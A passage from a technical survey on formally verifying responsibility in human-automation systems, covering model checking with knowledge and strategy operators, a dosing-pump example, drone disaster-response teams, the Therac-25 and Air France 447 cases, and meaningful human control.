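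To check a single strategy operator exactly, a program guesses a uniform strategy, deletes the transitions that strategy rules out, and runs an ordinary branching-time check on what is left. If strategy operators are nested, possibly with negations between them, the program may have to repeat this process, which is why the general problem is Δ₂P-complete.

Goals one step away are cheaper. Jamroga reports that checking them takes polynomial time for one or two people, but is NP-complete for three or more who must coordinate on the basis of different information. For the clinician alone, no strategy operator is needed. Let AX φ mean that φ is true at every possible next state, and recall that modeA and modeB are true at the outcomes that follow each mode. Then the formula

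K_c AX (modeA → safe) ∨ K_c AX (modeB → safe)

is true at lx and false at ux, just like 𝕂_c ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ X safe. A modeller should evaluate it only where the clinician is choosing, since elsewhere no next state has a new mode and the formula may be true for that reason alone. It also has to list every option, so it suits a pump with two modes better than one with a free choice of dose.

### Uniform strategies with perfect recall

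Alur and colleagues announced that this case is undecidable, based on unpublished work by Yannakakis, and Dima and Ţiplea later supplied the missing proof. Their proof uses Turing machines, idealised computers with an unlimited tape. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it halts.

Any Turing machine can be turned into a finite game with three agents. The third agent splits the play into branches, some of which represent cells of the tape. The first two agents choose the actions that simulate the machine's steps. For each pair of neighbouring branches, one of these two agents can't tell them apart, so it must take the same action on both. This passes information about what the machine is doing along the tape. The first two agents can avoid an error state forever exactly when the machine never halts. An algorithm that could always evaluate ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ G ok, where ok is false only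 in the error state, would therefore solve the halting problem.

The formula ⟨⟨d,c⟩⟩ G safe has the same form. The dosing model is still easy to check, because its decisions end after three steps and a program can list every strategy. The result matters more for a pump in continuous use, with repeated treatments, new labels and staff who remember earlier patients. A program can find the answer for some models of such a pump, but no program is guaranteed to find it for all of them. Jamroga notes that combining common knowledge with linear temporal logic and perfect recall also makes model checking undecidable.

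### Formulas about what somebody did

In seeing-to-it-that logic, checking whether a formula is true in a given model is usually easier than checking whether any model could make it true. Herzig and colleagues report that the second problem is undecidable once formulas refer to groups of agents, even without temporal operators. Checking a given model is still impractical because standard models contain infinite histories.

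The paper's own models start from a finite list of controls and attempts. At each step, the system either changes to a list with a smaller total length or stays the same, so it eventually settles. To evaluate what an agent sees to, the program needs to vary only the attempts that could make a difference given who controls what, so it can do the check in polynomial memory.

Since their language has no knowledge operator, it can express [c] X harm but not K_c [c] X harm. For the pump, a modeller can again use a formula that takes less computation to check, K_c AX (modeB → harm). This formula is true at lx, where the clinician knows that mode B will cause an overdose, and false at ux. If it is true and he picks mode B, he knowingly sees to the harm. For the developer's silence, a modeller can use K_d AX (unlabelled → stuck), where "unlabelled" is true at ux and uy.

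### The pump in the language of MCMAS

MCMAS is an open-source model checker for temporal, epistemic and strategic properties, which Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi present in *MCMAS*. It works symbolically, storing sets of states as compressed diagrams instead of listing each state. Its input language, ISPL, describes each agent by variables, actions, a protocol that determines which actions are available, and rules for how the variables change. The sketch below shows the main parts of the pump.

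```
Agent Environment
  Obsvars:
    stage : {training, labelling, treating, over};
    screen : {blank, showx, showy};
    mode : {unset, modea, modeb};
    reaction : {unseen, fine, overdose};
  end Obsvars
  Vars:
    type : {untrained, x, y};
  end Vars
  Actions = {trainx, trainy, wait};
  Protocol:
    stage=training : {trainx, trainy};
    Other : {wait};
  end Protocol
  Evolution:
    stage=labelling and type=x if
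      stage=training and Action=trainx;
    stage=treating and screen=showx if
      stage=labelling and type=x and Developer.Action=label;
    stage=treating if
      stage=labelling and Developer.Action=silence;
    stage=over and mode=modeb and reaction=overdose if
      stage=treating and type=x and Clinician.Action=pickb;
    -- similar lines for type y and for mode A
  end Evolution
end Agent

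Agent Developer
  Lobsvars = {type};
  Vars:
    aware : boolean;
  end Vars
  Actions = {label, silence, wait};
  Protocol:
    Environment.stage=labelling : {label, silence};
    Other : {wait};
  end Protocol
  Evolution:
    aware=false if aware=false;
  end Evolution
end Agent
```

Everybody can see the variables under "Obsvars". Only the developer can also see the type, because her "Lobsvars" line lists it. The clinician's block is similar, but it lacks that line, lists his own actions, and has "aware" set to true. The link between ux and uy follows from these variables, as in any interpreted system. The environment's five variables have 324 possible combinations of values, but the pump can reach only 15 of them.

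After short definitions of the propositions, the tracing requirement looks like this:

```
!E( !( !over and (
      ((K(Clinician, typex) or K(Clinician, typey)) and awarec)
   or ((K(Developer, typex) or K(Developer, typey)) and awared)
    )) U harm );
```

It contains no strategy operator, so the choice between definitions of a strategy does not affect it.

### Which strategies the tools accept

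If a modeller uses strategy operators, the choice of whether to require uniform strategies can reverse the verdict. MCMAS can check strategies with or without uniformity (its handling of uniform strategies has been more sophisticated since version 1.2.2), so a report should state which setting was used. Without uniformity, ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ X safe holds at ux and ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ G safe holds at r. An auditor who reads these results as "the clinician knew how to prevent the overdose" would wrongly blame him at uxB.

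Requiring uniformity corrects the result at r, but correcting the result at ux also requires the subjective reading of success. The tool STV (Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Knapik, 2019) uses that reading. It accepts only strategies in which the agent's action depends only on what it currently sees, and it tests them from every state the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. The clinician therefore fails at ux.

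The 2019 version of STV has a fixed set of scenarios and no general input language, so checking the pump would require adding a new scenario to the program. With MCMAS, it is safer to use the formula with K_c AX, which gives the right result at ux under any strategy setting.

### Ways round the hard cases

The simplest way to avoid undecidability is to restrict memory. In *Synthesis and Verification of Uniform Strategies for Multi-Agent Systems*, Pilecki, Bednarczyk and Jamroga argue that strategies without memory are in any case the most appropriate kind for specifying multi-agent systems. But the restriction can hide abilities that people or machines have. In *Towards the Verification of Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information*, Ferrando and Malvone (2021) give the example of a Mars rover that has to drive to a rock, photograph it and drive back. The rover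 is in the same state before and after taking the photograph, so without memory it must do the same thing both times. It therefore can't both take the picture and leave, although it could if it had memory.

A group that has a uniform strategy without memory also has one with memory, since it can ignore the past. A positive result for a single strategy operator therefore carries over to people who remember, but a negative result does not.

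Another option is to keep perfect recall but limit what is hidden from whom. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) prove in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* that model checking becomes decidable again when observation is hierarchical, meaning the agents can be ordered so that each sees at least as much as the next. The developer and the clinician meet this condition because the developer can distinguish everything the clinician can. Adding a test engineer who sees failure cases that the developer does not, but lacks her training data, would break the order.

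Ferrando and Malvone also mention work that restores decidability by making every action public. The pump does not meet this condition as it stands, because training is an action that the clinician cannot see.

#### Upper and lower bounds

STV can also bound the answer with two easier checks. For the upper bound, it checks whether the group could succeed with perfect information. If not, the group cannot succeed with less. For the lower bound, it checks a stricter formula whose truth guarantees that the original is true.

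The developer cannot ensure G safe at r even with perfect information, so the upper bound is enough to show that ⟨⟨d⟩⟩ G safe is false there. The method gives no verdict on the clinician's formula, ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ G safe. That formula is true at r with perfect information, so the upper bound does not rule it out. The correct verdict is "false", because the formula is false with uniform strategies, and so the lower bound cannot be true either.

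STV's other method searches for a strategy directly, building it step by step. It discards an option if another leads to only some of the same next states, since the narrower option leaves less uncertainty. Kurpiewski and colleagues compared both methods with MCMAS by checking whether the declarer could win the last tricks of a bridge game. On the second-smallest version, MCMAS took about 870,000 times as long as the direct search, and on larger ones it ran out of time. In another test, where teams of workers attack castles, no tool they tried could solve the largest version. They concluded that no tool then available handled even toy examples satisfactorily.

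#### Tractable sub-models

Ferrando and Malvone look for parts of the model in which the group has perfect information. They replace everything outside such a part with a single state, and make two versions of the result. In one, no proposition is true at the extra state, so any goal achievable there is also achievable in the full model. In the other, every proposition is true at the extra state, so any goal unachievable there is also unachievable in the full model. Beforehand, they give each negated proposition its own name, so that the replacement treats it like any other proposition. They then combine the results for the parts using an ordinary branching-time check.

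An extension of MCMAS implements this procedure, which stays within the complexity class of model checking the same logic with perfect information. Any verdict it gives is correct, but it may not reach one.

The procedure uses a definition of success that tests a strategy only from the actual state. Within the part of the model made up of ux, uxA and uxB, the clinician has perfect information because he can tell all three states apart. He can ensure that the state after ux is safe, so the procedure can correctly report that ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ X safe is true at ux. A modeller who wants to know whether the clinician could have identified the safe mode needs a different formula.

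#### Three-valued abstraction

Abstraction makes a model smaller by merging states. If a proposition is true at some of the merged states and false at others, a three-valued abstraction gives it the value "unknown" at the combined state.

If a modeller of the pump merges lxA with lxB and lyA with lyB, "harm" becomes unknown after a labelled treatment, but the tracing check still returns "false" because the path through ux to uxB is intact. If the modeller instead merges uxA with uxB and uyA with uyB, the only untraced paths end in states where "harm" is unknown, so the check returns "unknown". Both abstractions leave 13 states, but only the first keeps the information the verdict depends on.

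#### What "unknown" means

An "unknown" verdict means that the method has proved neither the formula nor its negation. The formula still has a definite truth value in the full model, which is "false" for both the clinician's strategy and the merged outcomes. Reporting "unknown" as a weak pass, or as evidence that nobody was responsible, would be a mistake. The modeller can separate the merged states again, run an exact search on the part of the model in question, or choose a simpler formula. When a program runs out of time or memory, the modeller is in the same position.

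### Responsibility without a search for uniform strategies

*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) instead considers one agent facing an environment, with goals written in linear temporal logic for finite sequences of events. In its example, a robot must look after a plant that rain may also water. If neither waters the plant and it dies, the robot is passively responsible, because a different strategy would have saved the plant in the same weather.

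A stricter notion of responsibility applies to agents that have no excuse. One strategy dominates another if it achieves the goal in every case where the other does. An agent is inexcusably responsible for an outcome if a strategy that dominates its own would have avoided that outcome.

Their framework fits the pump if the clinician is the agent and everything else, including the developer, belongs to the environment. In the model, he learns an unlabelled device's type only after he has picked a mode. At uxB he is passively responsible, since mode A would have been safe. But he has an excuse, because mode B is the safe mode on the other type and so mode A does not dominate it. At lxB he has no excuse, because following the label dominates every other strategy. These verdicts match those of the formulas about knowledge, although the framework has no knowledge operator.

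A clinician with an unlabelled pump can also use the method before acting, to work out that he risks passive responsibility whichever mode he picks. De Giacomo and colleagues provide algorithms for both uses and relate them to a family of 2EXPTIME-complete problems, for which the running time can grow as an exponential of an exponential. For a chain of people, the modeller would have to run the analysis for each person in turn and still check clause (b) separately.

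### Repairing the example

The counterexample from the labelling algorithm begins with the developer staying silent. Changing {label, silence} to {label} in her protocol in the ISPL sketch removes that option, along with the states ux and uy and the four outcomes after them.

| | With silence | Without silence |
|---|---|---|
| States | 15 | 9 |
| Transitions | 22 | 12 |
| Harmful outcomes | 4 | 2 |
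| Harmful outcomes preceded by a traced state | 2 | 2 |
| ¬E (¬traced U harm) at r | false | true |
| 𝕂_c ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ G safe at r | false | true |

In the new check, the algorithm starts with lxB and lyA. The only other states with transitions into this set are lx and ly, and both are traced, so the algorithm stops without reaching r. Both remaining overdoses now trace to the clinician, who knows the type and accepts that he is answerable. He also knows from the start how to keep the patient safe, because he can count on having a label to follow.

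After the repair, an overdose is still possible and half of the outcomes are still harmful. The repair also depends on the label always appearing. If a printer can fail, the environment can still produce an unlabelled device, so ux and uy return and the check fails again. A pump that does not start when its screen is blank would still pass, if the patient can safely go without the treatment.

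## Verified models of humans working with automation

The developer and the clinician are invented examples with simple jobs. Verified models of real human roles are rare. The most detailed covers emergency commanders who work with drones, and two others reconstruct accidents involving a radiotherapy machine and an airliner.

### Drone teams in disaster response

*Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (Abeywickrama and Ramchurn, 2023) models two teams that search a disaster area for casualties and resources. The first team has two drones, two bronze commanders, a silver commander and a planning program. The second has one of each. The teams share an environment agent, which records conditions such as rain, wind and visibility. The model has 11 agents in total, five of them human, and extends a preliminary version from 2019.

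In the emergency services, bronze is the operational level of command and silver is the tactical level. Bronze commanders watch the video from their drones and can fly them manually. Silver commanders work at a base station, where they create tasks and set routes, by hand or with the planning program. The model describes people and machines in the same format.

Three kinds of dilemma concern what a drone should do when every option may cause harm.

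| Situation | Options |
|---|---|
| The drone loses contact with its server for a long time | wait, or crash into an empty field, infrastructure, other aircraft, animals or people |
| The battery is almost empty over a full football stadium | crash into the stadium, or climb above 500 feet and hit a small passenger aircraft |
| The battery is low but an emergency landing is still possible | land among people, among animals or on infrastructure |
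| An intruder is on a collision course | hit the intruder, hit infrastructure, or climb above the safe altitude |

To resolve them, an engineer gives each consequence a whole-number utility and picks one of two principles. The utilitarian principle permits the action whose consequence has the highest utility. The do-no-harm principle permits any action whose consequence has a utility of zero or more. Over the stadium, if both crashes have negative utilities, do-no-harm permits neither, although the drone will come down somewhere. When a drone has lost contact, the engineer ranks a crash that damages only the drone above a long wait, because nobody knows where the waiting drone is and it endangers others.

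The fourth kind of dilemma is about authority:

- A bronze commander asks for manual control. The drone refuses if it is avoiding an emergency or its battery is low.
- A silver commander asks for new routes. The drone can refuse for the same reasons, and the planning program can refuse if the bronze commander is busy flying a drone.
- A failing drone can crash only into the team's own hangar or a public car park. It must ask the silver commander for permission to hit the hangar.
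- A drone asks a drone from the other team for its route. The second drone may conceal it if the first is on the ground.

### The formulas and the running time

Most of the formulas require one event to follow another at the next step. AG φ means φ is true at every state on every path, and AX φ means φ is true at every possible next state. The list below keeps the study's numbering but shortens the names. BC1 is the first bronze commander, SC is the silver commander and UAV is a drone.

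```
 1  AG(UAV1_Dropout -> AX SC_StopUAVs)
11  AG(BC1_RequestControl -> AX BC1_ControlAllowed)
12  AG(BC1_ControlAllowed -> AX BC1_Control)
13  AG(UAV1_ConsiderHangar -> AX UAV1_AskSC)
14  AG(UAV1_AskSC -> AX(SC_Authorise or SC_Reject))
15  AG(SC_Authorise -> AX UAV1_CrashHangar)
16  AG(SC_Reject -> AX UAV1_CrashCarPark)
17  AG(UAV1_AskStatus -> AX UAV3_GiveStatus)
20  AG(Env_Risky -> AX UAVs_OnGround)
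24  AG(UAV1_IntruderOrTooHigh -> AX UAV1_EmergencyAvoid)
25  AG(BC1_RequestControl ->
       K(BronzeCommander1, BC1_ControlAllowed))
26  AG(BC1_RequestControl ->
       GCK(BothTeams, BC1_ControlAllowed))
```

Formula 1 is the first in a chain of eight formulas. After one drone loses contact, the silver commander stops the second drone, which goes on standby while she requests new routes. The planning program then checks whether the bronze commander is free and computes a route, and the second drone sets off.

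Only formulas 25 and 26 in the article contain knowledge operators. GCK stands for common knowledge in a group. No formula contains strategy operators, although MCMAS supports them.

The model has about 7 × 10³⁸ reachable states, and MCMAS checked 31 formulas on it in 9.521 seconds. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn take this as evidence that the method scales. None of the formulas requires a search for strategies, which helps keep the checking fast. Testing whether a commander could knowingly have prevented a crash would require such a search, and might take far longer on the same model.

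Formula 25 does not match its description in the article. According to the description, when a drone is avoiding an emergency, its bronze commander knows that he cannot request manual control. But the formula leaves out the emergency and requires that whenever he requests control, he knows he is allowed to have it. Since people can know only what is true, the permission would have to exist when he makes the request, whereas in formula 11 it comes one step later. If the request and the permission are successive states of the commander, formula 25 fails as soon as he makes a request.

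A formula closer to the description would be

```
AG(UAV1_EmergencyAvoid ->
   K(BronzeCommander1, UAV1_EmergencyAvoid))
```

In MCMAS, a drone's local variables are private, so the commander knows about the emergency only if his own state, or an environment variable he can see, reflects it. It would be worth checking whether he knows, because a commander who doesn't know why his drone doesn't respond to his commands may keep trying to take control.

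### Using counterexamples to explain a refusal

When a formula fails, MCMAS can draw the counterexample as a graph of states, with each arrow labelled with the joint action taken. Engineers normally use these graphs to find design mistakes. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn also use them to explain why the model does not permit an action.

The failed check they discuss requires the silver commander to authorise the crash before the drone may use the hangar. The engineer follows the states in the counterexample and finds that the commander rejected the request, which is why the drone may not crash there. This check seems stricter than formula 14, which accepts either answer, so a refusal cannot make it fail.

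Formula 11 could explain a refused request for manual control in the same way. Read literally, it requires the drone to grant every request. If the drone refuses one because its battery is low, the formula fails and the path leads to the low battery. The refusal is correct behaviour, so an engineer who treats every failed formula as a fault might wrongly change the drone to hand over control in an emergency.

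The engineer can also step through the model one transition at a time. At an ethical dilemma, the simulation lists which actions are permitted, which are forbidden and why, and which principle was applied. These explanations are for the engineer, who also judges whether the model has resolved the dilemma correctly. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn acknowledge that a stronger measure is needed.

Two fairness conditions in the model restrict the check to runs on which the first team's drones keep returning to their tasks, so that no drone can delay its work forever. But unless the model lets a crashed drone start again, it also stops working for good, so the conditions could exclude the runs that end in a crash. Anyone reusing the crash formulas should also check them without these conditions.

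### How far the drone model reaches

Clause (a) requires the silver commander to understand what her answer about the hangar will cause, and in the model she does so automatically. Her refusal is part of her own local state, so it is true at every state she cannot distinguish from the actual one. If formula 16 holds, a crash into the car park follows from each of those states. Therefore K(SilverCommander, AX UAV1_CrashCarPark) is true whenever she refuses, even if nobody told the real commander about the car park. Any rule that starts from a person's own state gives that person knowledge in the same way, whether or not anyone informed them.

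The model does not represent clause (b). Its formulas determine who may decide, but not whether that person accepts being answerable for the result. A modeller could add a proposition such as aware_c for each of the five commanders and then check Single, the formula that requires one person to meet both clauses.

The model also omits the people who acted before the mission. The engineer's utilities determine what a drone without contact will hit, but neither the engineer nor the programmers of the planning software are agents in the model. After stepping through the simulations, the engineer may understand the drones better than any commander does. If so, no formula in the model can mention the person who best meets clause (a).

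### An operator's display and training

Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, offer a way to avoid such free knowledge. They keep the usual knowledge operator, following the account of knowledge that Moses developed with Joseph Halpern, and add a second one, K̂_h, for what a human operator h can be expected to conclude. It takes three steps to compute:

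1. **Display.** A function f_h lists the facts that the interface shows in the operator's present local state.
2. **Automatic conclusions.** A function a_h adds what any competent operator sees at once, such as which of two displayed numbers is larger.
3. **Training.** A finite set D_h contains rules of the form "if these facts hold, conclude φ". The operator applies each rule once and cannot feed its conclusion into another rule.

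K̂_h φ is true if φ is on the final list. For example, a pilot on final approach sees that the flaps are not fully extended and the landing gear is up. He automatically concludes that the aircraft is not ready to land, then uses a rule from his training to conclude that he should climb away and try again.

Unlike K_h, the new operator can produce false conclusions. If the warning light for low brake fluid is broken, a driver may conclude that there is enough fluid when there is not. Moses and Shamo therefore call a system sound if everything on the operator's lists, and every rule in her training, is true throughout the model. They call it adequate if it is sound and she also notices every unacceptable state:

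p_bad → K̂_h p_bad,

where p_bad means that the system's present behaviour is unacceptable.

They prove that in a sound system K̂_h φ implies K_h φ. The list depends only on the operator's local state, so if it contains φ at one point, it contains φ at every point where she has the same local state. Soundness makes φ true at all those points, which is the definition of K_h φ. Therefore, if she does not know φ in the ordinary sense, no truthful training can teach her to recognise it from that display.

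#### The Therac-25

Moses and Shamo apply this result to the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. In two of the accidents, the operator finished entering the treatment data, then went back and corrected it so fast that the machine missed the correction. The screen showed the new values, but the machine used the old ones.

In the model, the operator sees whether the data are missing, complete or complete with changes, and whether the machine is not ready, ready or treating. The proof compares two runs. In one, she changes the data while the machine is processing the first version, and it treats the patient with the old values. In the other, the machine processes both versions and treats the patient correctly. Her screen is the same during both treatments, so during the bad one she does not know that it is bad (K_h p_bad is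 false). Therefore, no training can make her knowledge adequate for this design.

The printed formula for p_bad leaves out the condition that the operator has changed the data, so an ordinary treatment without corrections also counts as bad. This doesn't affect the proof, because she changes the data in both runs.

The proof depends on what the operator remembers. Her local state contains the current screen but no clock or earlier screens. With perfect recall she might tell the two runs apart, because in the harmless one the machine processed the first version before she changed it. A real operator might not notice this difference or understand what it meant. Moses and Shamo do the proof by hand, but a program such as MCMAS could check AG (p_bad → K_h p_bad) on the same model.

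They propose changing the display. A correction would block treatment and turn the ready indicator red until the machine had processed the new data, so the operator would see "ready" only when the machine was ready.

#### The batch code again

The same operator helps with a problem in the dosing model, where a clinician who sees a batch code counts as knowing the controller's type even if the code means nothing to him. With K̂_c, a modeller can change the clinician's training without changing the states or links. If D_c contains the rule "this code means type x", K̂_c type_x is true at lx. Without the rule, K̂_c type_x is false there, although K_c type_x is still true. At ux, no truthful rule can make K̂_c type_x true, because the display is the same for both types.

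K̂_c also fits the word "understands" in clause (a) better than K_c does.

Adequacy covers only part of clause (a). It requires the operator to notice a bad state when it occurs, whereas the tracing condition requires an understanding of possible effects beforehand. In the Therac-25 model, the operator can do nothing once treatment has started, so a light that came on together with a wrong dose would satisfy p_bad → K̂_h p_bad without protecting the patient. The proposed display does better because it informs the operator before treatment, but the formula does not require this timing.

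Nothing in the framework corresponds to clause (b). It represents the designers and trainers only through the functions and rules they leave behind. The model can therefore show that the display made adequate knowledge impossible, but not whether anyone at the manufacturer knew this when the machine was sold. Group knowledge could help connect the operator with such people, but Moses and Shamo leave it to future work.

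### Inferring what a pilot did not know

An investigator may have good records of what somebody did but little evidence of what they knew. In *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer*, Ahrenbach (2018) infers what a pilot knew from what the pilot did. His example is Air France flight 447. Ice probably blocked one of the probes that measure airspeed, the readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft changed from a mode called Normal Law to one without certain protections against stalling. The pilot then pulled the nose up sharply.

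The logic has operators for knowledge, belief, actions and safe actions. Its central axiom is that a pilot performs an action only if he believes it to be safe. Let n mean that the aircraft is in Normal Law. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. The pilot pulls the nose up, so he believes that this is safe.
2. It is safe only in Normal Law, so he believes n.
3. Whoever believes something also believes that they know it, so he believes that he knows n.
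4. But n is false, so he does not know it.
5. If he had known that he did not know n, he would also have believed that he did not know it. This contradicts step 3, because the logic requires beliefs to be consistent.

The pilot therefore did not know that the aircraft was in Normal Law, and did not know that he lacked this knowledge. Ahrenbach suggests that a flight computer could make the same inference and restore the missing information as quickly as possible. He encodes the case in Coq, a program that checks proofs step by step, instead of searching the states of a model.

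This method finds failures of clause (a) that a record of actions alone would not reveal. But its central axiom assumes that no one knowingly does something unsafe. If a clinician read the label and deliberately picked the harmful mode, the logic would conclude that the clinician believed the mode was safe, and so would treat intentional harm as a mistake. An investigator should use the method only after excluding intent by other means. The logic also has no proposition for answerability, and its agents are the pilot, the co-pilot and the autopilot, which leaves out the people who designed the change of mode or trained the crew.

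### Work from 2025 and 2026

As of October 2026, no study from these two years appears to use knowledge or strategy operators to verify a model that includes human agents. Recent papers address human agents and these operators separately. *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (2025) covers missions that people and robots carry out together, but specifies properties in a probabilistic temporal logic without either kind of operator. *Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled By Epistemic Process Calculus* (2025) adds knowledge operators to alternating-time logic and provides a checking algorithm for multi-agent systems in general.

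In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight*, Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues (2025) use flight data from the Perun, a Polish rocket that carries experiments to the edge of space. They want to identify states from which the rocket might land in a prohibited area, so that an automatic system can shut down the engine. The agents they describe are the rocket's control systems, its surroundings and ground monitoring, rather than people with particular knowledge or duties.

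The logic would still suit a model that includes people. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^{≥d} φ means that group A has a strategy that achieves φ with probability at least d, whatever the others do. Strategies may be random, and the logic allows both objective and subjective readings of success.

For the pump, suppose the clinician at ux picks mode A with probability p. The patient is safe with probability p if the device is of type x and 1 − p if it is of type y. On the subjective reading, the strategy must work for both types, so the highest probability of safety he can guarantee is one half, by tossing a fair coin. At lx he can guarantee safety with certainty. He can therefore guarantee any required probability above one half with the labelled pump but not with the unlabelled one. On the objective reading, he can also reach certainty at ux by always picking mode A, so adding probabilities does not remove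 the need to choose the right reading.

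## Judging what a passed or failed check shows

Suppose a hospital must decide whether to accept a report that the repaired dosing pump, which always shows a label, satisfies the tracing requirement. The program has proved this for a model with nine states. Whether it is also true in the hospital depends on how well those states match the device and the people who use it.

A failure is easier to judge than a pass because it comes with a counterexample. A reviewer can check whether each of its steps could really happen. The original pump, for example, fails because the developer can stay silent. If the real pump doesn't start without a label, that path is impossible and the hospital can disregard the failure. A pass comes with no path to examine, so the reviewer has to examine the model's assumptions.

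### Whether the clinician understands the label

The repaired pump passes the check partly because the modeller assumed that the clinician reads the label and understands it. If the modeller adds a state where the clinician cannot read the label, an overdose can follow without anybody meeting both clauses, and the check fails. The program cannot detect that such a state is missing.

Kozlovski (2025) notes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the philosophical framework deliberately leaves open how much the responsible person has to understand, so that it can suit different kinds of system. The person might only need to know how a system typically behaves, or might need expert knowledge of its inner logic. But naming a responsible person is not enough to satisfy the tracing condition. After an Uber test car killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in 2018, for example,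 arbitrarily declaring the safety driver responsible would not have satisfied it. The driver would also have needed relevant training and a car that made it feasible to act on that responsibility.

Being able to intervene is poor evidence of understanding. Wood (2026) points out that an operator may have to press a button before a weapon fires and still not understand the machine or the situation. Similarly, a log entry showing that the clinician confirmed mode A does not establish that he knew why mode A was safe.

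Better evidence for the pump could come from several places:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | somebody taught him which mode is safe for each label | whether he remembers it |
| Written test | he can name the safe mode for each label | whether he looks at the label when he is busy |
| Simulated treatments | he acts on the label at working speed | whether the ward resembles the simulation |
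| Logs from real use | his choices match the labels in practice | whether he relies on the label or on something else |

In a simulator, researchers can also swap the labels. Clinicians who rely on them will then switch modes, while those who use another clue will not. The number of participants matters as well. If 60 clinicians take part and none makes a mistake, the true error rate could still be almost 5% at the usual 95% confidence level.

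A certificate for the people who oversee a system could combine such evidence. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviews proposals to certify autonomous systems and their overseers. Two problems remain in certifying the systems: how well they should have to perform, and how engineers can rigorously test for wrong and missed actions. Calvert also finds no framework that explicitly applies meaningful human control in healthcare, so the hospital would have to set its own standard.

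The model does make the assumption easy to find. A reviewer can see that the clinician has no link between lx and ly, and can ask for evidence that the clinician can tell the labels apart and knows what they mean. A sentence such as "users will receive adequate training" is much harder to question.

### Agents who know every consequence

In standard epistemic logic, people know every logical truth and every consequence of what they know, a property philosophers call logical omniscience. For example, *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) uses a proof rule by which every agent knows every theorem.

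The assumption that agents know everything that follows from their local state is especially unrealistic for the developer of a trained controller. If her local state contains the controller's code and all its learned parameters, she counts as knowing how it will dose every possible patient, because the doses follow from them. A real developer could have the same files and have no idea what doses the controller will give.

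The problem also affects the clinician. The formula informed_c requires only that he know the type, and the model takes for granted that he works out which mode is dangerous. Awareness logic, which Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern introduced in the 1980s, separates the two. For each person and state, the modeller lists the formulas that the person has in mind, and A_i φ is true if φ is on i's list. Explicit knowledge is then

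K_i φ ∧ A_i φ.

Let φ be AX (modeB → harm), meaning mode B is sure to cause an overdose. K_c φ is true at lx, but if the clinician has never thought about what the types mean for the modes, A_c φ is false, so he lacks explicit knowledge of the danger.

This adds little computing time, because the program only has to look up whether a formula is on a list. But the modeller has to fill in a list for every person and state, and needs evidence for each entry. The modeller also can no longer replace a formula with a logically equivalent one that is easier to check, because the two can have different values if only one is on the list.

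Bounded-reasoning logics instead limit how many reasoning steps a person can take. Moses and Shamo's operator K̂_h, for example, allows only one round of applying trained rules. Suppose the clinician has learned "this code means type x" and "type x overdoses in mode B". When he sees the code, he can conclude that the type is x, but he would need a second round to conclude that mode B is dangerous. A single rule, "with this code, do not use mode B", would solve the problem and would probably be better training too.

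The main drawback of following a person's reasoning over time is that it requires a larger model. Each state has to record which conclusions the person has already reached, and 20 possible conclusions give about a million combinations. The modeller also has to justify the limit on the number of steps, because a different limit may change the verdict.

Omniscience makes a failed check useful to a reviewer, because if a perfect reasoner could not work out the type from what the clinician sees, no real clinician could. So if the links are right, a check that fails because somebody lacks knowledge is strong evidence of a problem with the information they get. A pass means only that the information was available, which may be enough to show that someone was "in the position to understand" but not that they understood.

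The reverse is true of formulas that require ignorance, such as the one for a developer who failed to warn the clinician. Because the clinician knows more in the model than he would in reality, the check may miss cases in which he needed a warning.

### Moral understanding

The model represents clause (b) by the proposition aware_c, which is true wherever the modeller says it is. The proposition doesn't represent what the clinician thinks he is answerable for, or how he could answer for it. Kozlovski distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. A person is accountable for an action if others may blame them for it, answerable if they are in a position to explain or justify the action, and responsible in the sense of attributability if the action reflects their own values.

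He takes an example from earlier work by Baum and colleagues. Herbert, a manager, rejects April's job application because an accredited computer system recommends it. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to believe it isn't. Herbert isn't accountable, because he could not know that he was discriminating. He isn't answerable for the discrimination either, because he cannot explain the recommendation, and the bias does not reflect his values. A formal check could catch this case, since Herbert does not know about the bias and so fails clause (a).

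#### Reasons that do not settle the choice

Kozlovski's main argument is about cases that such a check would miss. Sometimes the reasons for two options neither make one better nor make them equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and thinks it is common.

A system may be unable to meet the tracking condition if reasons have no common unit of measurement, because it has to weigh the relevant reasons before it can act on them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose ranking reasons by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. Kozlovski objects that giving each reason a value requires a common unit, which may not exist. For example, if soldiers mutiny over unpaid wages, a program could calculate a "best" punishment from numerical weights for justice, deterrence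 and reconciliation, but the precision would be artificial.

The obligation logics described earlier have a similar limitation. They assign every history a number, so for any two histories, either one is better or they are equally good. To represent underdetermined reasons, a modeller would need an ordering that allows two histories to be incomparable.

The argument about tracing is that a doctor must be able to explain a decision to answer for it. Suppose a system recommends giving an organ to patient A instead of patient B, and the reasons do not determine who should get it. The doctor cannot explain the choice just by pointing to A's age, because other factors favour B. She would need to know how the system's designers had resolved such trade-offs. Kozlovski adds that a doctor who sees several reasonable options may be less inclined to challenge the recommendation, and may stop treating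 the decision as her own.

The same problem can arise with a pump that has two safe modes, where mode A relieves more pain and mode B keeps the patient more alert. Suppose an assistant recommends mode A. The clinician knows what both modes do and accepts that he is answerable, so he meets both clauses in the model, but he may be unable to say why he chose mode A.

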